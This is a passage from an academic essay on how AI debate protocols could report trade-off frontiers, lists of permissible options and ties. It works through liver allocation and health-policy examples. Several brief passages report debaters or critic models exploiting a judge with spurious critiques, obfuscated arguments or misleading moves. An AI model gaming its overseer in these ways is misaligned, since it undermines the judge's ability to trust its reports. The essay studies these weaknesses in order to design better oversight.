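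Real criteria are rarely independent. The frontier is shorter than these figures suggest if policies that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and longer if the criteria conflict. If every gain in benefit makes access less equal, for example, every option is on the frontier, even with only two criteria.

A debater can exploit this. Suppose Bob is defending D and is losing to B. He proposes a third criterion, ease of administration, on which D scores 7 and B scores 6. B no longer dominates D, so D joins the frontier. D is still a point behind B on each of the other two criteria, so it could outscore B only if ease of administration had more than half the total weight. If D led by 0.1 instead of 1, ease of administration would need more than 90% of the weight, but D would still be on the frontier.

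Splitting a criterion has the same effect and may look more respectable. Bob could divide medical benefit into benefit for children and benefit for adults, hoping that D is ahead for children. Removing a criterion can change the frontier just as much. If Alice persuades the judge to ignore equal access, only E is left on the frontier.

The judge cannot refuse to consider every new criterion, because some of them matter. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a plan to keep global warming below 2 °C at the lowest cost. The plan relies heavily on bioenergy, and a closer look shows that growing the crops could raise food prices. Food security then has to be added to the objectives. A debater who pointed this out would help the judge, even though the move has the same form as Bob's. The rules of the debate need some way to distinguish helpful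 additions from moves like Bob's, such as asking how much weight the new criterion would need before it changed the choice.

### How far should a donated liver travel?

In the United States, allocation rules determine how far a liver from a deceased donor may travel. Sharing organs over longer distances helps the sickest patients and reduces differences between regions, but it also costs more and keeps the organ without a blood supply for longer, which can damage it.

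In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the companion website to their 2020 paper, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues describe a simulation of this problem. They replayed records of waiting lists, patients' conditions and donated organs from 2010 and 2011 under different allocation rules. The rules belonged to seven schemes, each with adjustable settings, and Wang says there were hundreds of configurations in total. They ran the simulation 20 times for each configuration and averaged the results. They recorded deaths, transport distance and time, the share of organs that travelled by air, how sick patients were at transplant, and how much that differed between regions.

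One scheme, continuous scoring, has a single setting. Apart from the most urgent cases, which have priority within 600 nautical miles, it ranks all patients in the country by

score = urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

In an invented example, one patient has an urgency score of 30 and is 400 nautical miles away, and another has a score of 25 and is 50 nautical miles away. At λ = 0.01 they score 26 and 24.5, so the sicker patient comes first. At λ = 0.02 they score 22 and 24, so the nearer patient does. When λ is zero, distance does not count. Each value of λ is a separate option with its own predicted deaths, travel and regional differences, so changing λ step by step traces out a curve of trade-offs.

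Once someone has fixed λ, the rule produces a ranking for every liver, so no doctor or computer has to weigh fairness against deaths for each one. The hard choice is which rule to adopt. Bertsimas and colleagues plotted trade-off curves that show which rules are dominated, and left that choice to policymakers.

On 4 February 2020, the US transplant network replaced the boundaries between donor service areas with circles around the donor hospital (Wood, 2023). This policy, called Acuity Circles, uses radii of 150, 250 and 500 nautical miles and belongs to one of the seven schemes in the simulation.

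*Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* reports a later simulation that comes close to a real case of dominance. It compares Acuity Circles with a score that combines several considerations into one number for each patient.

| Simulated result, average of 50 runs | Acuity Circles | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over three years | 7,771 | 7,679 |
| Average travel distance (nautical miles) | 273 | 264 |
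| Median travel distance (nautical miles) | 201 | 186 |

The composite score is better on all three measures, with 92 fewer deaths, and it keeps the other measures close to their current values. If it is even slightly worse on any of them, both policies are on the frontier. It also makes livers travel further to the most urgent patients, while shortening the journey for everyone else. Anyone who counts travel for the most urgent patients as a separate criterion would put Acuity Circles back on the frontier, much as Bob did with D. Most people would probably still prefer the composite score if the simulation is right, but readers of a report that listed the two policies without the figures would not see how strong the case for it is.

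The scores on these frontiers are predictions. The University of Maryland's *Study Suggests Fixes for Persistent Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplants* describes research finding that the new policy introduced in 2020 had not significantly reduced regional inequity and that more viable organs were going to waste. A policy that looks fairer in a model may not turn out fairer in hospitals, although this research does not directly test the simulation by Bertsimas and colleagues. A frontier should therefore indicate how uncertain its scores are, especially where a small error could decide whether one option dominates another.

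The transplant network has been moving all its organ-allocation policies towards continuous scores since 2018. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, later work by members of the same group, presents a method that lets users explore the frontier instead of reading a fixed list. This could help when the frontier is long, since a user can, for example, set a maximum number of deaths and see which options remain.

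### Mapping pathways without recommending one

Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose something similar for large scientific assessments of environmental policy, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Researchers would act as mapmakers, working out several policy pathways, each a combination of goals and ways to reach them, and describing their likely consequences, including side effects. Policymakers would then choose between the pathways after a public debate. The IPCC's working group on limiting climate change already did this to some extent in its 2014 report, which explored the implications of different levels of ambition without recommending one.

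They don't recommend a pathway because nobody can identify the best one before exploring the consequences of the alternatives, and even then the uncertainties are so large that an objective answer is practically impossible. A map of alternatives also makes it harder for politicians to claim that science leaves them no choice. None of these reasons depends on the pathways being incommensurable. They would justify presenting alternatives even if one pathway were the best, so such a map is not evidence of a tie.

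A frontier takes the criteria as given, whereas Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect people to revise their goals as they learn what pursuing them would involve. In the bioenergy example, policymakers might add food security to their objectives and then reconsider the 2 °C goal itself. People with opposed values may also find that they can support the same course of action, which could be B in the health-service case.

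Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge the objection that whoever chooses which pathways to map has a great deal of influence over the decision. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other stakeholders to help select the pathways, and want the selection to reflect the main political disagreements. This helps, but the people with the most influence over the selection may also have the most to gain from leaving something out.

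The same problem affects any frontier, because an option can dominate only if someone has proposed it. If nobody had thought of B, the frontier would be A, C, D and E. D would look like the only moderate policy, and a user could choose it without learning that a better one existed.

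## When may a debate list several options as permissible or declare a tie?

The frontier in the health-service case includes policy E, which ranks first only if benefit gets more than 95% of the weight. To leave E out, a debate has to limit which weightings it treats as permissible. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) defines how options compare under the orderings that remain. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two options are equal if every permissible ordering ranks them level. If some permissible orderings favour A and others favour C, the two are incommensurable.

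An ordering is permissible in this sense unless people ought not to have it. Several orderings can be permissible because reasonable people can, within limits, weigh the same criteria differently.

### From permissible weightings to a list

A debate could apply the definition in three steps.

1. Fix the permissible weightings.
2. Find the option with the highest overall score under each.
3. Report every option that comes top under at least one of them.

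In the health-service case, A's overall score is 2 + 7w and C's is 9 − 7w, where w is the weight on benefit. If w may be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, C scores highest when w is below 0.5 and A scores highest when w is above 0.5. No other policy scores highest anywhere in the range, so the list is A and C.

If only weights from 0.55 to 0.7 are permissible, A is best across the whole range and the debate should name it the winner. Listing C as well would mislead users into thinking that policy is a reasonable choice, when it is worse than A at every permissible weight.

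Each policy's score changes in a straight line as w changes, so the winner can change only where two lines cross, and the judge doesn't have to try every weight. With more criteria, a computer can check each option by linear programming, a standard way to find out whether any weights satisfy a set of linear conditions.

Permissible orderings don't have to come from a weighted sum. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow the influence of one criterion to depend on how an option does on the others. The square-root formula from the last section ranks B first when the two criteria have about equal weight, so if that formula is also reasonable, B belongs on the list. Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow for reasonable disagreement about how well an option does on a criterion. If a judge could reasonably give C a 7 for equal access instead of a 9, B would rank first for weights between 0.4 and about 0.43.

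### When almost every weighting agrees

An option that wins under nearly all permissible weightings can seem like the overall winner. If the range ran from 0.49 to 0.7, A would beat C over about 95% of it. Hájek and Rabinowicz call this "almost better". They think that incommensurability comes in degrees. For example, Einstein and Bach are hard to compare as geniuses, Einstein and Schumann are less hard, and Einstein and Salieri are not hard at all.

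But treating "almost better" as "better" can mislead a user over several debates, as Hájek and Rabinowicz show with four options and three permissible orderings.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 1 | Option 3 | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 4 |
| Ordering 2 | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 4 | Option 3 |
| Ordering 3 | Option 1 | Option 4 | Option 3 | Option 2 |

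Two of the three orderings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3. Someone who followed the majority at each step would move from option 1 to option 4, which all three orderings rank below option 1. With more options, the majority at each step can be arbitrarily close to unanimous.

Such a cycle can't occur in the health-service case, where only one weight varies. A policy that beats another over more than half the range also beats it at the midpoint, and the scores at the midpoint can't form a cycle. With three or more criteria, cycles can occur.

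The size of the majority also depends on how one measures the range. A beats C over two thirds of the weights from 0.4 to 0.7. But a judge could describe the same range by how many points of equal access a point of benefit is worth, which runs from 0.67 to 2.33. A wins whenever this number is above 1, which is 80% of the range. Hájek and Rabinowicz use the comparisons people already accept to work out how much each set of orderings counts, so the result can't settle a disputed comparison. A report would do better to give the weight at which the answer changes, which is 0.5 here.

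They developed the idea of degrees to block an argument in population ethics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call it a step forward but argue that it blocks the argument only with serious drawbacks. A debate can use the basic definition without taking a side in this dispute.

### Should B be on the list?

One of two well-known rules is to list every option that scores highest under at least one of the weightings being considered. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls these options V-admissible, or E-admissible (the more common term) when the scores are expected values. Levi and his critics mostly discuss people who can't settle on one probability for each outcome, but the mathematics is the same for people who can't settle on one weight for each criterion.

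The other rule, maximality, keeps an option unless a single rival beats it under every permissible weighting. Levi traces the term "maximal" to a 1970 book by the economist Amartya Sen. In the health-service case, maximality keeps B as well as A and C. B beats A by 5 to 4.8 at w = 0.4 and beats C by 5 to 4.1 at w = 0.7, so neither A nor C beats B at every permissible weight. Maximality excludes D and E because B beats D, and A beats E, at every permissible weight.

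| Permissible weights on benefit | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A, C, E | A, B, C, E |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | A, C | A, B, C |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | A, C | A, C |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | A | A |

With no limit on the weights, maximality gives the whole frontier. The two rules disagree about B only if the range of weights extends both below about 0.43 and above about 0.57. Otherwise, both rules give the same result here.

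Levi argues for E-admissibility because maximality ignores how much better or worse the options are. In his example, a person can bet on an event, bet against it or refuse both bets, and any probability for the event is permissible. If each bet wins $55 or loses $45, then at every probability at least one bet has a higher expected value than refusing. If each wins $45 or loses $55, refusing is best when the event is about as likely as not. E-admissibility therefore rules out refusing only in the first version, while maximality keeps all three options in both.

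Similarly, maximality lists A, B and C whether B scores 5 or 6 on both criteria. B would be the best policy for weights between about 0.43 and 0.57 if it scored 6, but with its actual score of 5 it is not the best for any weight.

Levi compares choosing an option that is best under no permissible valuation to accepting a claim one has already ruled out. The analogy is persuasive if the permissible weightings cover every reasonable way of comparing the policies. A health service that chooses B can then be sure that some other policy was better, even though it can't tell which.

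Supporters of maximality can answer that nobody could tell the health service what it should have chosen, because neither A nor C was better than B under every permissible weighting. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. Under maximality, they can still avoid any option they already know is worse than another.

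Seamus Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* gives a different argument for maximality. If a diner would accept steak over fish and also over chicken, steak should still be acceptable when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility violates this principle because it accepts B when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is C, but not when all three are available.

Bradley admits that maximality is too generous, because it keeps an option even when a rival beats it almost everywhere. He therefore treats it only as a way to rule options out. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu hasn't said that the remaining dishes are equally good, or even good.

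This suggests using a different label for each rule. A and C are permissible, since a reasonable judge could rank either first. B is only "not ruled out", and a report could mention it separately for readers who doubt the scoring formula or want a compromise. Calling all three permissible would hide that no permissible weighting puts B first.

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin propose a criterion between the two rules that limits how far a maximal option may fall short of being E-admissible. A simple way to apply this idea to B is to measure how far it trails when it comes closest to winning. This happens at w = 0.5, where B trails A and C by half a point, so a judge who thinks half a point is too little to matter could include it.

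A cautious judge might use a third rule, which picks the single option whose lowest score across the range is highest. That is B, which always scores 5, while A can fall to 4.8 and C to 4.1. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example with three options in which this cautious rule selects only the middle one, E-admissibility rejects only that one, and maximality keeps all three. Levi allows the cautious rule only for choosing among E-admissible options, which would select A with the scores above. The same scores and range can therefore produce four different verdicts, so a reader needs to know which rule the judge applied.

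### Why comparing two answers at a time is not enough

A standard debate compares two answers, which is enough to apply maximality. The judge can hear a debate about each pair of options and drop any option that loses to the same rival at every permissible weight. Because the scores are linear in the weight, the judge only has to check the two ends of the range.

Schervish and colleagues point out that E-admissibility can't be determined by comparing options in pairs. B survives separate debates against A and C, even though it is never the best of the three. To discover this, the judge has to compare all the options together under each weighting.

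A tie between two options doesn't show that both are permissible. Suppose Alice proposes A and Bob proposes B. B is ahead when benefit gets less than about 0.43 of the weight and A is ahead above that, so the judge would be right to say that neither is better. But another option, C, beats B at every weighting where B beats A, and a user who hears only that A and B tied might choose B without learning this.

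The two rules can agree if the health service may also choose by lottery. A coin toss between A and C has better average scores than B on both criteria, so maximality then rejects B too. Schervish and colleagues restate the statistician Peter Walley's theorem that the rules always agree when every such lottery is available and the permissible set includes its boundary. Levi thinks that having every lottery available is the exception, and a health service that has to announce one policy may well be unable to use a lottery.

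### An ensemble of judges

The judge in a debate could have the permissible weightings built in. Wang suggests an AI agent that contains several reward models, each scoring options with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option first, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard. He takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury.

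For example, one model gives benefit a weight of 0.4 and scores policy C at 6.2 and policy A at 4.8. Another uses a weight of 0.7 and scores A at 6.9 and C at 4.1. The models rank the policies differently, so neither policy wins. The rankings would still differ if A improved slightly, as they should if the policies are incommensurable.

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the eight votes came from a single judge model. A split among them shows that the model is unsure or inconsistent, but not why. In Wang's ensemble, each member's weights are known, so the report can link the disagreement to a difference in values.

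The ensemble has to cover the range of weights well. If B scored 6 on both criteria, it would be best in the middle of the range, but the two models at the ends would still choose A and C, so B would never be listed. Adding models helps, but it costs more and makes it more likely that a faulty model will break unanimity. The ensemble's choices also don't show whether the models disagree because they use different but reasonable weights or because one of them scored the options incorrectly.

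Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, a method that looks for choices that perform acceptably across a range of possible weights. Robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, whereas Wang assumes that no set is uniquely correct. The calculations may look similar, and he thinks engineers could adapt some of the techniques. He says he doesn't aim to test whether the ensemble is technically feasible, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. He presents the proposal for AI agents in general, not for debate.

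### Ranking values instead of weighting them

Some judges may be willing to rank values without putting numbers on them. Value-based argumentation, a method from research on computer models of argument, needs only a ranking. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon presented it in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) as a way to model disagreements in which neither side can prove the other wrong. Each argument is linked to a value, and whether one argument defeats another depends on which value ranks higher.

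In *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation*, Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson describe two arguments, one of which attacks the other. An audience that ranks the attacker's value higher accepts only the attacker, while an audience that ranks the other value higher ignores the attack and accepts both. The attacker is "objectively acceptable" because every audience accepts it, and the attacked argument is "subjectively acceptable" because only some audiences do.

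This is close to the difference between a winner and a permissible option. A debate could name a policy as the winner if the case for it held under every ranking of the values, and list several policies as permissible if the case for each held under at least one. It could also apply the distinction to individual arguments. The objection that B beats D on both criteria holds whichever value comes first, while whether the objection that A gives less equal access than C holds depends on the ranking.

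But a simple ranking of the values ignores amounts. If benefit always comes first, E defeats A because it scores 0.1 higher on benefit, even though it scores 2 lower on equal access. If equal access comes first, C wins, so the list would be C and E instead of A and C. Rankings are useful for showing which arguments depend on a value judgement, but choosing between these policies also requires a view on how much of one value to give up for another.

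### What an explicit tie must state

A tie needs to name the options, give the reason why none of them wins, and state the range of weightings that the judge considered. In the health-service case it could read as follows:

*The debate considered policies A to E, and both debaters accepted the scores. A and C are permissible. Benefit may count for 0.4 to 0.7 of the total weight. C is best below 0.5 and A is best above it, and neither debater gave a good reason to exclude either part of the range. No single policy beats B throughout the range, but B is never the best.*

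Naming all five policies shows that the judge compared more than just A and C. The reason for the tie matters because a debate can also end without a winner when the options are equal, the judge lacks information or the argument has failed. The range lets users with a firm view about the weights choose despite the tie, so someone who would give benefit a weight of 0.6 can choose A. The range also shows whether the options tie because they are equal, as they would if 0.5 were the only permissible weight.

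Medical guidelines already include verdicts of this kind. Many panels use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence and word their recommendations. It distinguishes strong from conditional recommendations and lets a panel make a conditional recommendation for either of two options.

In the American Society of Hematology's 2019 guideline on immune thrombocytopenia, a disorder in which the immune system destroys platelets, the panel twice suggested either of two drugs and told readers what could decide the choice. For some adults with long-lasting disease, it suggested either eltrombopag or romiplostim and noted that patients may prefer a daily tablet or a weekly injection. For the first course of steroids, it suggested either prednisone or dexamethasone and noted that dexamethasone may suit patients who highly value a fast response.

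The panel also rated the certainty of the evidence as very low in both cases. Under GRADE, a recommendation can be conditional because the evidence is weak, because benefits and harms are closely balanced, or because patients' values differ. Readers can't tell from the label alone which reason applies, so they can't tell whether a better trial would produce a winner. A debate that copied GRADE's wording would therefore need to add the reason. It would also need to state the range of weightings, since a remark about what patients may prefer leaves out how strong the preference has to be.

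### Who sets the permissible range?

The main objection is that this only moves the dispute to the range of weights. If Alice persuades the judge that benefit must get at least 0.51 of the weight, A wins outright. If Bob persuades the judge to allow 0.49, C is back on the list. Whoever sets the range can therefore decide the result, perhaps before the debate begins and without the user noticing.

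The best reply is that naming a single winner requires the same kind of decision, and usually a more precise one. To choose between A and C, a judge has to say which side of 0.5 the weight falls on, and a scoring system has to use an exact figure. Wang describes how self-driving cars choose a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by testing them in scenarios, and nobody claims that the results represent a defensible ethical judgement. A stated range at least shows the user where the value judgement lies.

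People can also agree on a list without agreeing on the range. One person might allow weights from 0.3 to 0.6 and another from 0.45 to 0.9, but both ranges produce the list A and C. They only need to agree that weights on both sides of 0.5 are reasonable and that nobody should give benefit more than about 95% of the weight. Bradley makes a similar point about probabilities, that when a person's uncertainty is moderate, ruling out the options that another option beats across the whole range of probabilities is often enough to settle the choice.

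The debate also needs a default for weightings that nobody has discussed. Levi holds that every probability a person hasn't ruled out remains permissible. If the same rule applied to weights, Alice would have to give a reason for excluding every weight below 0.5, or C would stay on the list. A drawback of this default is that a debate that started with every weight from 0 to 1 would list E until someone argued against it.

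This leaves open who has the authority to exclude a weighting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow normative standards that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. For the health service, patients, doctors and taxpayers could agree on the range of weightings before the debate, and the judge would only apply it. If they agreed only on a very wide range, the list of permissible options would be long, but it would accurately reflect how little they had settled.

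The reply is weakest when the limit of the range is unclear and lies close to the point where the answer changes. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that the set of permissible orderings can be vague. Suppose everyone agrees that 0.4 is too low a weight for benefit and that 0.55 is acceptable, but nobody can say whether 0.48 is acceptable. Then it is also unclear whether C belongs on the list. The judge could report that C is permissible only if some weight below 0.5 is, and let the people who set the range decide whether any such weight is permissible.

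## How can debaters contest a frontier, a list or a tie?

Irving and colleagues sketched how a debater might argue for a tie. In their holiday example, Alice can claim that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. An advantage of Alaska offsets his if the judge considers the two incomparable, so Alaska's glaciers may offset Bali's warm sea.

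Someone who says that neither place is better claims to know something about both, so Alice's claim is not quite the admission of ignorance they take it to be. Still, the judge should reward either kind of claim only if Alice also shows that it is justified. Otherwise she could answer every question with "nobody can tell", and debate would be useless.

A losing debater also has reason to want a draw, and Buhl and colleagues note that an obfuscated argument could force one in older protocols. If the judge reported that draw as a tie between the options, a debater could protect a bad policy by making a confusing argument.

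Irving and colleagues also describe how to test such a claim. Suppose the question is who wins a board game with best play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game will run too long to resolve. They then play, with Alice stalling and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. A claim that two options tie needs a similar test, in which the other debater gets a fair chance to break the tie.

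Developers would notice if Alice admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they may miss cases where she should have admitted it and Bob could not win by pointing that out. The user is then given a single winner and has no reason to doubt it.

### When a small advantage should not earn a tie

The rule works badly if the judge treats any two different kinds of advantage as incomparable. Suppose Alice claims that policies A and E are too different to compare. Bob replies that A scores 2 points higher on equal access. Alice answers that E scores 0.1 higher on benefit, which is a different kind of good, and the judge upholds the tie. By that standard, nine of the ten pairs of policies would tie, all except B and D.

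The judge therefore has to compare amounts. When the weight on benefit ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, a point of benefit is worth at most 2.33 points of equal access. E's 0.1-point lead on benefit is then worth at most 0.23 points of equal access, which is too little to offset the 2-point difference in equal access, so Bob wins.

A and C pass the same test. A leads by 7 points on benefit, and C leads by 7 on equal access. A's lead is worth between 4.7 and 16.3 points of equal access, depending on the weight. C's lead falls within that range, so the judge cannot say that either advantage outweighs the other.

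Subtracting the overall scores gives the same answer more quickly. Where w is the weight on benefit,

A − C = 14w − 7,

which runs from −1.4 at w = 0.4 to 2.8 at w = 0.7. The sign changes within the range, whereas A stays ahead of E throughout. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) proves the general version for students whom a decision-maker scores on several criteria. The comparison between two students is unsettled exactly when one allowed set of weights puts the first at least level and another puts the second ahead.

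Alice can therefore support a tie with two weightings, one for each option, such as 0.7 for A and 0.4 for C. Bob can break it by showing that her sums are wrong or that one of her weightings is not permissible. Six of the ten pairs still tie under this test. A judge who allowed every weight from 0 to 1 would again find nine ties, so the balance problem remains as a dispute about the range of permissible weights.

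### A protocol for challenging a list

The closest published model for contesting a whole list is the debate format in *Writeup*, from research at OpenAI in late 2019 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. Both sides make short arguments and then object to parts of each other's. A debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. The next round is about one challenged objection, and whoever wins that round wins the whole game. Dishonest debaters had often moved away from weak points in the group's earlier, free-form debates, and this format stops them.

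They tested these rules on physics puzzles that were meant to have one clearly right answer. Some puzzles had a reasonable case for a different answer, which they counted as a problem with the question. Their debates therefore offer no evidence about lists.

The protocol below adapts their rules to lists. It is a reconstruction, not a published design, and no experiment supports it.

1. The judge announces the options, the criteria, a starting range of weightings and the rule for the list. Here, an option belongs on the list if it has the highest overall score under at least one permissible weighting.
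2. Alice proposes a list. For each option on it, she names a weighting under which that option is best.
3. Bob accepts the list or makes one challenge, with evidence.
4. Alice concedes, in which case Bob wins, or she contests the challenge.
5. If she contests it, the rest of the debate is about that challenge alone, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

The judge has to announce the rule first because different rules give different lists. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares six of them. Step 1 uses E-admissibility, so Bob can object to B even though no single rival always beats it.

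| Bob's challenge | What he must show | How Alice can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An option on the list is never best | Rivals that between them beat it at every permissible weighting | One permissible weighting at which it is best |
| The list omits an option | A permissible weighting at which that option is best | A rival that scores higher at that weighting |
| A weighting is not permissible | A trade that the weighting implies and the judge rejects | Reasons for the judge to accept the trade |
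| A criterion is missing | A consequence that matters and would change the list | Evidence that it would not change the list, or that another criterion covers it |
| A criterion counts twice | One consequence that raises the score on two criteria | A difference between what the two criteria measure |

Either side can also dispute a score, such as A's 9 for benefit. That is an ordinary debate about facts.

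Once the judge has fixed the scores and the range of weights, arithmetic settles the first two challenges. Suppose Bob says that Alice omitted E, which is best at w = 0.96. His arithmetic is right, since E scores 8.74 there and A scores 8.72. But 0.96 is outside the range, and at that weight a point of benefit is worth 24 points of equal access. To win, Bob would have to persuade the judge to permit that trade-off.

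To exclude a weighting, Bob can restate it as a trade that is easier for the judge to assess. At w = 0.4, for example, losing three points of benefit to gain two points of equal access leaves the overall score unchanged. If the judge finds that trade unreasonable, 0.4 is too low. Excluding 0.4 alone would not remove C from the list, because C is best at every weight below 0.5. To remove C, Bob would have to argue that a point of benefit is always worth more than a point of equal access.

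A debater who argues that a criterion is missing should state the weight at which adding it would change the list. Bob's earlier argument for D would fail this test, because ease of administration needed more than half the total weight to rank D above B.

Double counting can turn a tie into a win. Suppose Alice adds a third criterion, survival, which measures the same thing as benefit, and gives each of the three a weight of one third. Benefit now effectively has two thirds of the weight. A scores 6.67 and C scores 4.33, so Alice appears to have shown that A wins.

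Bob may have trouble proving that two criteria overlap, because Alice can change what she means by "benefit". Barnes and colleagues met the same problem in a debate about an iceberg, where one debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and the air inside it. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before it was clear which answer would help. Bob could ask a copy of Alice from step 2 whether benefit includes survival. If the copy says yes, he can quote the answer to show that she counted survival twice. If it says no, she has to explain what A's 9 for benefit measures.

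Bob may also make false challenges that sound convincing. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by another group, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The cap they placed on critiques guards against this, but they say it also stopped their critic from explaining itself fully. A cap might do less harm here, because a challenge about B needs little more than a few policies and weights. Kenton and colleagues also found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, and that letting Alice reply to Bob made up for this. That is a reason to keep steps 4 and 5, even if Bob's evidence looks conclusive.

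### Removing B from the list

Suppose Alice proposes A, B and C. She can defend A by naming w = 0.6, where A scores 6.2 and no other policy scores more than about 5.5. She can defend C by naming w = 0.4, where C scores 6.2 and the next-best policy, B, scores 5.

B always scores 5, so to defend it Alice needs a weight at which no other policy scores more than 5. Bob says there is none, because C beats B at weights up to 0.5 and A beats it from 0.5 up. The judge can check this with four scores. C scores 6.2 at w = 0.4 and 5.5 at w = 0.5, while A scores 5.5 at w = 0.5 and 6.9 at w = 0.7. All four are above 5, and scores change linearly with the weight, so C or A also beats B at every weight in between.

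One witness would not be enough, because neither A nor C alone beats B at every permissible weight.

With more criteria, Bob may need more witnesses, but never more than there are criteria. This follows from Helly's theorem, a result in geometry about when convex sets share a point. With 100 policies and three criteria, Bob would need at most three rivals as witnesses to remove an option from the list, if any set of rivals can remove it.

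None of this removes B from the trade-off frontier. To remove an option from the frontier, Bob needs a single rival that dominates it, and no option dominates B. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) even describes a ranking built entirely from weighted sums that can put an option like B at the top. Debaters therefore need to know whether they are contesting a frontier or a list, because evidence that defeats B on one is irrelevant to the other.

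### "There exists" and "for all"

The difference between defending and removing an option matches the alternating steps in the theory of debate. Write S(X, w) for the overall score of option X at weight w. Then X belongs on the list when

∃w ∀Y S(X, w) ≥ S(Y, w),

meaning that at some permissible weight, no rival Y scores higher. It does not belong when

∀w ∃Y S(Y, w) > S(X, w),

meaning that at every permissible weight, some rival does.

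The first formula has the same form as the two-move debate in *AI safety via debate*, where Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every reply. To defend B, she has to name a weight. Bob then replies with a rival, and the judge compares the two scores at that weight. If she names 0.5, he can reply with A and win by 5.5 to 5. One rival is enough to win the debate because Alice has committed to one weight, but Bob needs both witnesses to show the user that no other weight would have worked for her.

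If Bob says that Alice left out an option, they swap roles, so he names the option and a weight, and she names a rival. In both cases the judge answers a yes-or-no question about whether one option scores higher than another at a particular weight. A judge who can return only one bit can therefore oversee a debate that ends in a tie, as long as nobody asks the judge to pick the better of A and C.

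With five policies, the judge could do all these sums without debaters. Debate becomes more useful when there are too many possibilities to search. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example in its study of Bench-Capon's value-based arguments. Ten values can be ranked in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. Deciding whether at least one ranking supports an argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether every ranking supports it is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works for either problem.

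Checking one named ranking is easy, though. In their example of a city development project, six arguments appeal to sustainability, economics or traffic. One sustainability argument attacks another, so ranking the values cannot directly protect the one under attack. But an economics argument attacks the attacker, and a traffic argument protects the economics argument. A debater only has to name the ranking "traffic first, then economics, then sustainability" for the judge to follow the chain. Someone who claims that no ranking supports the attacked sustainability argument loses as soon as the opponent names this one.

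### One debater can win when no option does

When Bob removes B from Alice's list, he gets a reward of 1 and she gets 0 because he was right about B. The user's answer depends instead on how the policies compare, so the user is still told that A and C are both permissible and that neither is better.

A debate can also produce the same answer with the rewards reversed. If Alice proposes only A and C, and Bob claims that C is never best, she can win by naming w = 0.4, where C is best. The user is again told that A and C tie. Both debates are still zero-sum. Neither debater is rewarded for the tie itself, because rewarding ties would raise separate problems.

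Irving and colleagues already allow a debater's reward to be separate from the answer to the question. They suggest that the judge could punish a debater whom the opponent has caught being misleading, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice loses at once if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, whether or not her conclusion is true. Debates that end in these ways have a winner but no answer, whereas a debate over a list produces an answer that is separate from who won.

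*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) treats the rule for picking the winner as the key problem. In its model, the debaters only want to win, and the person who set up the debate chooses the rule knowing this. For example, a politician might consult two economists about the minimum wage, one who wants it raised and one who does not. The politician rewards the economists under a chosen rule only in order to learn about the policy.

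Checking the user's answer also takes more rounds than deciding the reward. Suppose Alice proposes A, B and E, but B and E do not belong and C is missing. Bob can win by showing any one of these three mistakes, and a training debate can stop there. But if he wins by removing E, the remaining list of A and B is still wrong. The corrected list has to go through further rounds until Bob has no more challenges before it is given to the user.

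This arrangement may favour Bob, because Alice has to make the right decision about all five policies, while he needs to find only one mistake. To address this kind of advantage, Irving and colleagues suggest running two debates on the same question with the roles swapped and judging which debater did better overall. Doing so doubles the amount the judge has to read.

### When both debaters propose the same list

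Some experiments don't allow debaters to agree. Carro and colleagues, for example, assigned their AI debaters opposing statements and told them not to concede. This rule works when one statement is true and the other is false. But if Alice's list is correct, Bob must still attack it, and he can succeed only by misleading the judge.

The original rules allow agreement, so Bob could accept a list of A and C. The judge would then give each debater half a point, and the user would receive the list. Each debater would also get half a point if both had proposed A alone.

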